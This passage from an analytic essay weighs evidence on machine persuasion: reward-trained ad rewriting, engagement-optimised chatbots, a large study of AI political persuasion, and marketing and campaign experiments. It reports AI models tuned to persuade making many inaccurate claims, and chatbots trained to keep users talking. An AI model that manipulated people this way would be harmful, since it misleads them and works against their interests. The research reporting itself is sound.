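Advertising platforms need simulated people less because they record what millions of real people do. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used such records to train AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisements. It is part of a Meta tool that suggests variations on an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. The tool's earlier models learned by imitating rewrites, some written by people and some by a larger model.

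Advertisers on Facebook often run several texts with the same picture and audience. Jiang and colleagues paired such texts and marked the one with more clicks per view as preferred. They trained a reward model on the pairs, using the same formula as for human preferences, so that in effect thousands of Facebook users had rated each text by clicking or not clicking. Then they trained the language model to maximise:

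predicted appeal − penalty for straying from the original model − penalty for length

The first penalty stops the text from deteriorating into odd phrasing that happens to score well. The second was needed because the model tended to write advertisements that were too long.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the best imitation model, and they created about 640,000 ad variations. AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. Given the standard error, the true relative gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, which may explain some of the gain, since Meta's system favours whichever variation is doing best.

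This is good evidence that training on behaviour works outside the laboratory, because the people who saw the advertisements were using Facebook as usual. It also shows that better wording can achieve only a little there, since about 97% of views still led to no click.

Companies can train conversation partners in a similar way. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta repeatedly improved its social chatbots using traffic from its users. In seven-day randomised tests, seven of eight new models increased the breadth and depth of engagement, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. A chatbot trained this way learns what keeps people talking, which could make it better company or just harder to stop using.

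### The levers of political persuasion

The best evidence on how much each kind of training adds to a model's persuasiveness comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, before the comparison with champion debaters. In three survey experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers measured their effect in the same way as in the debater comparison.

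A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's opinions 2.9 percentage points more than a 200-word message from it, which moved them by 6.1 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. One was imitation, in which they fine-tuned open Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The other was a reward model, which they made by training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from any point in a conversation, how persuasive it would turn out to be. They used it in this way:

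1. The participant sends a message.
2. The persuading model writes at least 12 possible replies.
3. The reward model predicts how persuasive the conversation will be if it continues with each of them.
4. The participant sees only the reply with the highest score.

Suppose a resident tells the town's chatbot that a swimming pool will put up taxes. One candidate reply praises swimming, another gives the cost per household, and a third asks what the resident would rather spend the money on. If the reward model predicts final ratings of 52, 58 and 55, the chatbot sends the reply about cost. The chatbot chooses its reply this way at every turn, but the persuading model itself never changes, unlike AdLlama.

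Choosing replies this way added 2.32 points to the open models' persuasive effect. It made a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Selection may have succeeded where imitation failed because a collection of "successful" conversations includes many that had no effect. A reward model also learns from noisy examples, but its examples include failures, which it can compare with the successes.

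The table sets these gains beside the others that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. All figures are percentage points.

| Change | Added effect | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 one | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Reward model with open Llama models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training on text | 1.59 | 10.6 |
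| Reward model with commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ only in OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so the largest gain in the table is the least understood. The reward model may have helped commercial models less because their candidate replies were more alike, so picking the best one made less difference.

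The effect of size was clearer when the researchers gave open models of different sizes identical post-training. Each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 points. This is a fair measure of what more learning from text contributes, and it is a modest gain for the expense. A persuader with little money could gain more from a reward model or a better instruction.

Personal information added little, even when it included the participant's age, politics and reasons for their view. This suggests that much the same arguments worked for most people on these issues.

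### Facts, and the cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. Across the instructions, each extra fact-checkable claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions in the study. The researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so something that accompanies facts, such as an air of authority, may explain part of the effect.

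More claims also meant more false ones. The researchers used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by about 2 percentage points, and OpenAI's new post-training lowered GPT-4o's by more than 12.

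The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of those were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition. If such a conversation lasted nine minutes, the participant would get a new claim every 24 seconds and have little chance to check any of them.

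However, false claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that a model that needs more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. If so, a model that could look up enough true facts might be just as persuasive without becoming less accurate.

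### Does social skill require feelings?

Some object that a machine without feelings can't learn what moves people. They argue that we know a remark will hurt because we know what being hurt is like, and that a machine has no such experience to draw on.

The objection confuses predicting an emotion with having it. A persuader needs to predict that a sharp reply will make someone defensive, and it can learn to do that from past cases. A con artist can foresee a victim's trust without feeling it. The selfish adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game won people's trust and exploited it using a model of human choice with no more than ten units, which hardly anyone would credit with feelings. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model was also trained to predict a person's next message and whether they would feel understood.

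Language models contain something that corresponds to emotions. In research discussed in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), Anthropic identified 171 representations of emotion concepts, such as frustration and desperation, inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. These representations track the emotional tone of a conversation and influence what the model writes. Anthropic calls them "functional emotions" but does not claim that Claude feels anything. The paper disputes even this weaker label, because the representations don't reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions as emotions do in animals. But a model doesn't need that reorganisation to persuade people, provided it can tell when someone is frustrated and adjust its reply.

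A better version of the objection is that feelings are a source of information. A person can imagine being in an unfamiliar situation, while a machine has only its data. This may be why digital twins missed some common human biases. It might also help explain why, in the levers study, models told to listen closely and validate people's emotions before arguing did worse than models told simply to be persuasive. But listening also leaves less time for facts, so the result may have nothing to do with empathy. If this version is right, machines will make particular mistakes, which developers can look for and train on. Whether people can feel understood by a machine, and whether a friendship needs feeling on both sides, are separate questions.

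### What the training signals leave out

A machine learns to produce whatever its developers reward, and they reward what they can measure quickly. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train AdLlama on purchases, but purchases are so rare that the data are mostly noise. If 2% of people who click go on to buy, detecting a 6.7% improvement in purchases takes roughly 50 times as many views as detecting the same improvement in clicks. So AdLlama learned to get clicks, although text that makes more people curious enough to click may not lead to more purchases.

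Training for political persuasion has a similar gap. The reward model in the levers study learned from ratings people gave right after a conversation, and nothing in the training favoured replies with lasting effects. More than half of the persuasive effect was gone a month later.

Ratings can also point training in the wrong direction. In the petition experiments of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the more people felt they had learned, the more their attitudes changed, with a correlation of 0.87 across conditions in the first experiment. The correlation between feeling informed and signing the petition was −0.15, indistinguishable from zero. Of the eight strategies, telling the chatbot to give facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. A campaign that trained its chatbot on attitude ratings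 would probably end up with one that gives facts and gets fewer signatures.

Companies could collect better feedback. A chatbot provider can see what returning users ask for months later, and a shop can see who buys again. But it is hard to tell which words were responsible. If someone has 300 conversations with a chatbot between June and November and then votes differently, the training procedure has to divide credit for that one outcome among thousands of replies and everything else that happened to that person in those months.

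## What does marketing show about influencing buyers?

Marketers have faced this difficulty for much longer than AI developers have. They can see what people buy, but they struggle to tell which of their words, if any, led to a purchase. The argument's second premise is that marketers have still developed systematic knowledge of some human behaviour, including patterns in what people buy, rules for influencing them, and measurements of how much advertising sells. A machine could learn all of this, but how much it would gain depends on how good the knowledge is.

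### Patterns in buying

In 1963 William McPhee described a pattern that became known as double jeopardy, and the marketing researcher Andrew Ehrenberg later developed it into a law of repeat buying. Small brands suffer twice: fewer people buy them, and those people also buy them slightly less often. A simple formula describes the pattern:

w × (1 − b) = roughly the same number for every brand in a market

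Here b is the share of people who buy the brand at least once in a given period, and w is the average number of purchases per buyer in that period.

Suppose 10% of households buy a small brand of coffee, and those households buy it twice a year on average. The number for this market is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. If 40% of households buy a large brand, the formula predicts that they buy it 1.8 ÷ 0.6 = 3 times a year on average. For every 100 households, the small brand makes 20 sales a year and the large brand makes 120. The large brand has four times as many buyers, but they buy it only one and a half times as often.

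*Double Jeopardy*, a study that retests the law about fifty years after McPhee described it, sets out a proof that rests on two assumptions. One is that buying one brand makes a household neither more nor less likely to buy another. The other is that every brand's customers buy the same amount of coffee in total. If these are the only two brands, the totals are:

small brand's buyers: 2 + (40% × 3) = 3.2 purchases a year
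large brand's buyers: 3 + (10% × 2) = 3.2 purchases a year

The small brand's buyers look less loyal because many of them also buy the large brand, while few of the large brand's buyers buy the small one. This can happen even if nobody likes the large brand more.

Real markets come fairly close to the formula's predictions. In the US in 1985, 24% of households bought the leading instant coffee, 3.6 times a year on average, and 6% bought the smallest brand listed, 2.6 times on average. The formula predicts 3.1 and 2.5 times. *Double Jeopardy* tested the law 32 times on more than 500 brands, in markets including shampoo, chocolate in Egypt and commercial aircraft, and found the pattern every time. *Double Jeopardy Beyond FMCG* (Manaresi, 2025) also found it in online fashion shops.

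The formula is better at predicting roughly how often people buy a brand than at telling similar brands apart. Researchers tested it on ten kinds of British groceries in 1998 and 2014, and its predictions were off by 19% on average. The average correlation between predicted and actual purchase rates was only 0.4, below the 0.6 that earlier researchers had considered acceptable. The correlation was close to zero for tea bags and premium ice cream, because supermarkets' own brands dominate those markets and their buyers purchase them unusually often.

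*Why Modeling Averages Is not Good Enough*, by Bongers and Hofmeyr, criticises the law's reliance on averages. An average of three purchases a year could mean that every customer buys three times, or that a few buy every week and the rest buy once. The difference matters to a marketer deciding whom to approach.

The main lesson for a persuader is that brands grow mostly by finding more buyers, and seldom by getting existing buyers to buy much more often. Many companies have tried to get around this by building emotional ties with customers, under names such as "brand love", but few have succeeded. This is a mild warning to anyone who expects a friendly relationship to lead to sales, although a machine, unlike a brand of coffee, can hold a conversation. A machine could use the formula to forecast a rival's repeat sales accurately, but the formula doesn't explain how to win more buyers.

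### Cialdini's rules

Rules of influence are meant to fill that gap. The psychologist Robert Cialdini published the best-known set in his 1984 book *Influence*, drawing on experiments and on time he spent among salespeople, fundraisers and advertisers. He named six principles and later added a seventh. A gym that wants new members could use them like this:

- Reciprocity: people return favours, so the gym offers a free training session before asking anyone to join.
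- Commitment and consistency: people try to act in line with what they have said, so it asks visitors to write down a goal.
- Social proof: people copy others, so it mentions how many neighbours are members.
- Liking: people agree more readily with someone they like, so it hires friendly staff.
- Authority: people defer to experts, so it quotes a doctor.
- Scarcity: people want what is hard to get, so it announces that only ten places remain.
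- Unity, the later addition: people favour members of their own group, so it presents itself as a gym for local families.

A language model can apply such rules easily, since its training text contains many explanations and examples of them. But the rules don't specify how large an effect will be, and they can conflict. A gym could appeal to scarcity by advertising that it has only ten places left, or to social proof by advertising that it has just signed up its thousandth member. The owner can't tell from Cialdini's list which message would bring in more people, or whether either would bring in enough to cover the cost of the leaflets.

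Some of the rules are also easier than others to use honestly. Telling people that the gym has only ten places left gives them a relevant fact if it is true, but manipulates them if there is plenty of room.

### Nudges at scale

The best evidence on the size of such effects comes from governments, which have set up more than 200 teams around the world, often called nudge units, to apply behavioural science to public services. A nudge changes how a choice is presented so that people are more likely to pick one option, without forbidding the others or significantly changing what they cost. Some nudges use Cialdini's rules, while others are simpler, such as reminders and shorter forms.

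*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares the results of every trial that two of the largest American nudge units had run with those of nudges reported in academic journals. For example, one unit's letter encouraged members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan, and a city's postcard urged people to repair their homes. The table combines the main results with details from the paper's 2020 draft.

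| | Trials in academic journals | Trials by nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | 505,337 | over 23 million |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| People who acted without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from a nudge | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small trials made worse. Suppose a nudge really raises sign-ups by 1.4 percentage points, from 26% to 27.4%. In a trial with 484 people in each group, chance typically produces a difference of about 2.8 points. Researchers usually count a result as statistically significant only when it is about twice that size, or 5.5 points here. A trial of this nudge could therefore reach significance only by overstating the true effect about fourfold. If researchers write up the trials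 that reach significance and not the others, readers will see mostly large effects.

The journals show signs of this. In the 2020 draft, papers whose strongest result narrowly passed the usual threshold outnumbered those that narrowly missed it by more than four to one. The nudge units' records showed no such imbalance, because the units kept every result.

Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. Academics more often used face-to-face contact, while the nudge units mainly sent letters and emails. A conversation with a chatbot is in some ways closer to face-to-face contact than to a letter, so the small average effect of government letters is an uncertain guide to what a machine could achieve by talking to people.

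An effect of 1.4 percentage points can still be worth having. If a government adds one sentence to a letter it already sends to a million people, about 14,000 more of them will act, at almost no extra cost. The figure excludes changes to the default option, such as enrolling everyone in a pension unless they object, which tend to have larger effects. But a default changes what happens to people who do nothing, so a persuader can use it only if they control how the choice is set up.

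### The gym megastudy

Separate trials are hard to compare because they involve different people and different behaviour. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, avoided this problem by testing 54 programmes at once on members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists designed the four-week programmes, which used messages and small rewards to encourage people to exercise more. Cialdini co-wrote the study. The 61,293 participants had signed up for a programme to build exercise habits, so they did not need convincing that exercise was a good idea.

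About 45% of the programmes significantly increased visits. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, gives the increases as 0.14 to 0.40 visits a week, from a baseline of 1.48 among people who received nothing. The best programme paid people a few cents' worth of points for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

The researchers also tested a basic package, in which people planned their visits, received reminders and earned about 22 cents per visit. The more inventive programmes added fairly little to this. Shaywitz (2022) reports in *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don’t Fall Into The Cynicism Trap* that the best programme increased visits by 27% compared with no programme, but by only 16% compared with the basic package. Few other programmes clearly beat the package.

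The study included a direct test of social proof. Four programmes sent people quiz questions about how many Americans exercised at least three times a week. Their effects, which Collins lists, do not follow the rule:

| What people learned about others | Extra gym visits a week |
|---|---|
| Many exercise, and the number is rising | 0.345 |
| Few exercise | 0.193 |
| Few exercise, but the number is rising | 0.052 |
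| Many exercise | −0.030 |

The plain message that many Americans exercise came last of all the programmes, though it should have done better than the message that few do if people simply copied others. Among the four, only the difference between the top and bottom rows was too large to put down to chance, so the study doesn't refute social proof, but it does show how little social proof helps in choosing between particular messages. The messages also involved some deception. One group was told that 73% of Americans had exercised three times a week in 2016, while another had to choose among answers between 35% and 44%.

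Chance also makes the best programme look better than it is, a problem known as the winner's curse. Each programme had only about a thousand participants, and judging from Collins's figures, the average for each was typically off by about 0.07 visits. If every programme had added 0.2 visits, chance alone would have made the best appear to add about 0.36 and the worst about 0.04. The actual range was wider, from −0.03 to 0.40, so the programmes probably did differ, but by less than the ranking suggests.

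### What experts can foresee

Behavioural practitioners, public health academics and members of the public tried to predict the results of the gym study before seeing them. According to Shaywitz, their forecasts showed "no robust correlations" with the actual effects and were "9.1 times too optimistic". This seems to reflect badly on the practitioners, though the test was partly unfair to them. Collins points out that each forecaster judged only three programmes, and that each programme received as few as five forecasts from practitioners. The forecasters were also trying to rank programmes whose effects were hard to distinguish in the experiment.

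A later megastudy sent nearly 700,000 customers of Walmart's pharmacies either one of 22 sets of text messages about flu vaccination or no message. Duckworth and Milkman (2022) report in *A guide to megastudies* that all 22 sets raised vaccination rates. The most effective set told people that a vaccine was "waiting for you", and later experiments suggested that it worked partly by making the offer seem exclusive, which fits Cialdini's idea of scarcity. This time the forecasters saw every message, so they had a better chance of predicting the results. Collins reports that members of the public did well, with a correlation of 0.6 between their predictions and the results, but found no correlation for the scientists who had designed the messages.

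Experience with results may help more than theory. In the 2020 draft of *RCTs to Scale*, the median forecast for the nudge units' average effect was 4 percentage points, but among nudge practitioners it was 1.95, much closer to the actual 1.4. People who regularly see the outcomes of complete sets of trials seem to learn how small the effects usually are. Knowing the usual size of effects is a different skill from knowing which message will work best. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* that neither researchers nor practitioners can reliably predict when a nudge will work, fail or backfire.

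Language models predicted the results of survey experiments well, so a machine might do better than these experts. But the effects in those experiments ranged from small to large, which makes them easier to rank. When 22 texts all ask people to get the same vaccine, their effects differ so little that even an excellent forecaster would often pick the wrong text as the most effective.

### A/B tests and clicks

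Marketers who can't predict which message will work can test several. In an A/B test, a company shows one version of an advertisement or web page to a randomly chosen group and another version to a second group, then compares the results. Medical trials use the same design. A company can run an A/B test on its website in an afternoon, but choosing which result to measure is difficult.

Suppose a shoe shop has two advertisements. It shows each to 100,000 people chosen at random, and shows no advertisement to another 100,000:

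| Group | Clicks | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Sees advertisement A | 3,000 | 60 |
| Sees advertisement B | 2,500 | 70 |
| Sees no advertisement | none | 55 |

Advertisement A got far more clicks than B. But 55 people in the group that saw no advertisement also bought shoes, so the best estimate is that A caused 5 purchases and B caused 15. A shop that compared A and B only by clicks would have chosen the one that sold less. A shop without the third group might have credited A with all 60 purchases, twelve times the estimate.

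These estimates are also uncertain, because the number of purchases in a group of this size typically varies by about 8 through chance alone. All three advertising choices might be equally good. The difference of 500 clicks, however, is nearly seven times what chance would typically produce. The shop therefore knows which advertisement gets more clicks but not which sells more shoes, which makes it tempting to judge them by clicks.

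Clicks overstate persuasion because some people click by accident or out of curiosity, and others have already decided to buy and just use the advertisement as a link. Companies also aim their advertisements at likely buyers, who would buy more than average anyway. Clicks can also miss persuasion, as when someone sees an advertisement, doesn't click, but visits the shop a week later because of it.

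### What eBay learned by stopping

The online marketplace eBay is the clearest example of a company advertising to customers who would have come anyway. It used to pay search engines to show an advertisement to people who searched for "eBay", and many of them clicked on it. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, describe experiments in which eBay stopped paying for these advertisements. People clicked on the free link instead, and the advertisements turned out to have had no measurable short-term benefit.

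Clicks to eBay from the search engine MSN fell by 5.6%, according to Blake and colleagues' 2015 supplement, but that figure doesn't account for the time of year. To correct for this, they compared MSN with Google, where eBay was still buying the advertisements.

eBay also advertised to people who searched for products, such as a type of guitar. These advertisements did influence people who were new to the site or seldom used it. Most of the money, however, went on clicks by regular users, who would have shopped there regardless. The average return was negative, although the advertisements really persuaded some people. A company that could show them only to newcomers might have made a profit, so better prediction of individuals would be valuable here. The company would need to predict who would change their behaviour because of the advertisement, though, and the most obvious prediction, who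 is likely to buy, would lead it straight back to the regular users.

### Television, and why firms keep paying

Television advertising by well-known brands gives similar results. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated how sales of 288 brands responded to it. The response is expressed as an elasticity, the percentage change in sales when advertising rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.01, a brand that increased its advertising by 10% would sell 0.1% more. The estimates were substantially smaller than those in earlier research, and many were negative or statistically indistinguishable from zero.

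For more than 80% of the brands, the last dollar of advertising brought in less than a dollar of profit, so most of these firms would have made more money by advertising less. Only a third of the brands earned a positive return on their television advertising as a whole. These are mostly familiar products, and an unknown brand might gain more, as eBay did among people who were new to it. Still, professionals with large budgets made these advertisements, which on average had very little effect on what people bought.

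Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, suggest that so many firms could overspend for so long because the returns are hard to measure. They analysed 25 field experiments by large American retailers and brokerages, which had spent $2.8 million on online advertising and in most cases reached millions of customers. Even so, the typical range of plausible returns was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a firm might be unable to tell whether it had lost half its money or made a healthy profit.

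The reason is that people's spending varies enormously compared with the cost of advertising to them. Most customers buy nothing in a given week, and a few spend a lot. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of sales was commonly ten times the average. Suppose a shop's customers spend $10 each on average, with a standard deviation of $100. The shop spends 10 cents per person on a campaign and keeps half of every extra dollar of sales as profit. Its return is:

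return = (extra sales per person × 0.5 − $0.10) ÷ $0.10

The campaign breaks even if it adds 20 cents of sales per person. If it adds 30 cents, the return is 50%. To tell these two cases apart, the shop has to detect a difference of 10 cents in spending that varies by $100. Even with a million people who see the advertisements and a million who don't, the estimate of extra sales would have a margin of error of about 28 cents either way, or about 140 percentage points of return. Narrowing the margin to 10 cents would take almost 8 million people in each group.

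An earlier version had the blunter title *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013). Critics of advertising face this problem as well as advertisers, because an experiment that finds no significant effect may have missed a profitable one. Shapiro and colleagues' results are more informative than any single campaign because they cover so many brands. eBay's are too, because the company could switch off a large part of its advertising, but an ordinary shop can't run either kind of study.

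### Advertisements matched to personality

Advertising might work better if each person saw a message that suited them. The best-known test of this idea is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues. They used people's Facebook "likes" to guess traits such as extraversion, and wrote different advertisements for each group. In one of three field experiments, a beauty retailer's advertisements showed lively social scenes to extraverts and quieter scenes to introverts. Across the experiments, which reached more than 3.5 million people, matched advertisements received up to 40% more clicks and led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or general ones.

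Almost everyone who saw the advertisements, matched or mismatched, bought nothing. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. If half of those people had seen matched advertisements and half mismatched ones, a 50% advantage would mean about 15 purchases per 100,000 people instead of 10. That difference could still be worthwhile for a retailer.

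Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the advantage might not come from matching. Matz and colleagues chose which groups to target, but Facebook's system chose which members of each group saw each advertisement, favouring those who seemed likely to respond. The extraverts who saw the lively advertisement may therefore have differed from the extraverts who saw the quiet one. If those who saw the lively one were keener shoppers, they would have bought more whichever advertisement they saw. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's system was highly unlikely to explain their results.

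The objection is methodologically sound because the studies did not randomly assign advertisements to individuals. This makes the size of the effect uncertain but doesn't show that it is zero. To settle the matter, a company would need to identify a group of extraverts and randomly show each of them one of the two advertisements. A retailer might not care whether psychology or Facebook's system produced its sales, but the difference matters a great deal for the idea that a machine could persuade people by knowing their personalities.

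Other evidence suggests that personal tailoring is hard to do well. In the levers study, using personal information made AI only slightly more persuasive. Duckworth and Milkman acknowledge that researchers have not yet learned much from megastudies about what works best for whom, even with hundreds of thousands of participants. Political campaigns have made bolder claims about microtargeting voters.

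### What a machine could inherit

The most useful thing a machine could learn from marketers is their habit of testing. They write several versions of an ad, show them to random groups, keep the best and start again. A language model can write the versions very cheaply, as AdLlama did on Facebook. AdLlama's ads got more clicks, but eBay's experience shows that more clicks don't necessarily lead to more sales.

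A machine can write many versions of an advertisement, but extra versions bring diminishing returns, and a shop has a limited number of people to test them on. Suppose the true click rates of the possible advertisements follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation equal to 10% of the average. The best of 10 advertisements would typically be about 15% better than average, and the best of 1,000 about 32% better. A hundred times as many advertisements would roughly double the gain, if the shop could identify the best one. But with the same audience, each advertisement would get a hundredth as many views, so the typical error in measuring its click rate would be ten times as large.

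A very large platform has less of this problem, because it can pool results from millions of customers and thousands of advertisers. It could also withhold advertising at random from some people, as eBay did, and train a model on the difference in sales. The model would then learn how advertising affects sales, which marketers have mostly had to guess. It would still need enormous amounts of data to learn about sales as small and irregular as those in Lewis and Rao's experiments.

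Marketers know even less about influence over long periods. Megastudies have mostly tested what messages and small rewards do over a month or two, and brands that try to win customers' affection seldom change how often people buy. Tests of advertisements also don't show how well a chatbot could persuade people by answering their objections and asking what they want. Sales staff do both, but few companies randomly assign customers to different conversations and record what each person said and later bought. Duckworth and Milkman suggest that future megastudies test more social experiences, such as bringing people together in groups, and follow participants for longer.

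## What do election campaigns show about influencing voters?

Political scientists have more experience than most companies at assigning conversations at random. Samuel Eldersveld tested ways of getting people to vote in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in the 1950s, but such experiments remained rare until Alan Gerber and Donald Green of Yale University revived them in 1998. They randomly chose which of about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, would receive visits, phone calls or letters urging them to vote. Visits raised turnout substantially, letters raised it slightly, and phone calls had no effect. Campaigns had mostly relied on experience to choose between these methods. *I Know What You Did Last Election*, an article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, gives the two researchers and their colleagues part of the credit for a renaissance in the field.

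Canvassing trials have to allow for people who don't answer the door. Those who do answer may vote more often anyway, so researchers compare everyone on the visiting list with everyone in the control group, then adjust:

effect on people reached = difference in turnout between the groups ÷ share of the visited group who answered

Suppose canvassers visit 1,000 voters and 300 answer the door. If turnout is 42.4% in the visited group and 40% in the control group, the visits raised turnout by 2.4 ÷ 0.3 = 8 percentage points among people who answered, but the 1,000 visits produced only 24 extra votes.

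Turnout is easy to study in the United States because whether someone voted is a public record. How they voted is secret, so researchers who study persuasion have to use surveys or neighbourhood results. Campaigns therefore get much better feedback on getting people to vote than on changing their minds.

### Getting supporters to vote

Persuading an opponent to switch sides improves a candidate's margin by two votes, while getting a supporter to vote instead of staying at home improves it by one. Mobilising supporters is easier, though, because they only have to act on a preference they already have.

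In *Social Pressure And Voter Turnout* (2008), Gerber, Green and Larimer tested whether people would be more likely to vote if others might find out that they hadn't. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, summarises the design in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*. Eleven days before Michigan's August 2006 primary, Gerber and his colleagues sent one of four letters to each of 80,003 households, and nothing to another 99,999. Every letter told people to do their civic duty and vote, and three added social pressure.

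| What the letter added | Turnout | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | 29.7% | – |
| Nothing beyond civic duty | 31.5% | 1.8 |
| Researchers are studying whether you vote | 32.2% | 2.5 |
| The household's own voting record | 34.6% | 4.9 |
| The neighbours' voting records too | 37.8% | 8.1 |

The last two letters also warned that people would be told afterwards who had voted. The one with the neighbours' records produced one extra vote for about every 12 registered voters who received it, an effect similar to that of a canvasser's visit. J-PAL puts its cost at $1.93 per extra vote, compared with about $20 for canvassing. Green himself estimated $3 to $4 in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Keeping up with the Joneses at the polls*, compared with $60 for ordinary direct mail.

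In the gym megastudy, by contrast, telling people that many Americans exercise had no measurable effect. The Michigan letter told people that others would know whether they voted, which seems to influence people much more than knowing what others do.

The letter also had drawbacks that the price per vote leaves out. Many recipients phoned the researchers to ask to be taken off the mailing list, and a candidate who sent such a letter might lose their goodwill. The setting also favoured the letter, since few of the races were competitive and only 17.7% of Michigan's registered voters took part. People who had received the letter remained more likely to vote in three later elections, but not in the presidential election of November 2008, when most people had stronger reasons to vote.

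A machine would have no special advantage with this method. The letter contained little argument and worked because it used real neighbours and a public record, so better writing would probably have added little.

Aggarwal et al. (2023) conclude from a field experiment that even large digital advertising campaigns in presidential elections are likely to have only modest effects on which side's supporters turn out. Even so, *Data campaigning* argues that data-driven methods have done much more to raise turnout and donations than to win people over.

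### Changing people's minds

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined the results of 40 earlier field experiments and reported nine new ones. In both sets, campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. The new experiments increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, so the result does not depend on a few small trials.

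Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions to the average effect of zero, according to a summary by PoliSciData, a political science website. Campaigns could persuade people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. They could also persuade people long before election day, but researchers found this effect when they measured it immediately, and it tended to fade.

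Campaigns can change some minds early in the race, but the change may not last until the vote. A change late in the race would not need to last long, but by then most voters have chosen a side and heard the case for it many times.

Better targeting can help campaigns persuade voters. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*, describe how Working America, a labour organisation, ran early experiments to learn which kinds of voters responded to its canvassers. It then concentrated on those voters, who remained persuadable until election day. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing people by polling, past experience and intuition. Working America had found a way to direct its effort at people who would change their behaviour because of it, which eBay could not easily do.

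Small average effects could also hide large ones that cancel out, if an advertisement won over some groups and repelled others. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck looked for such differences during the 2016 presidential race in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020). In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they showed a new sample of Americans one or two current campaign advertisements or, for comparison, an advertisement for car insurance. In all, 34,000 people took part in 59 experiments on 49 advertisements.

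On average, an advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Coppock and colleagues found no strong evidence that the effects depended on the viewer's party, whether the state was competitive, who paid for the advertisement, or whether it attacked or promoted a candidate.

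The results of single experiments looked much more varied. Effects on opinions of a candidate ranged from nearly −0.5 to 0.43 points. The upper figure is a correction from *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*. Chance could explain nearly all of that range. If journals had published only the few significant results, as they tended to do with nudges, readers might have invented theories about why some advertisements worked very well and others backfired.

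Everyone in the treated groups watched the advertisements, which is more attention than most campaigns can expect. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested online advertisements in ordinary use by randomly choosing which voting precincts would receive them. The advertisements appeared more than 1.1 million times and had only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. In a 2006 field experiment in Texas, Gerber and colleagues randomly varied where and when the governor's re-election campaign bought television airtime. They found a strong effect on support, but it was gone within about a week.

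### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing, a kind of doorstep conversation, has changed voters' attitudes in ways that lasted for months. The canvasser asks for the voter's view, listens without judging, and exchanges personal stories with them. In a conversation about transgender people, for example, they might discuss a time when the voter was treated badly for being different.

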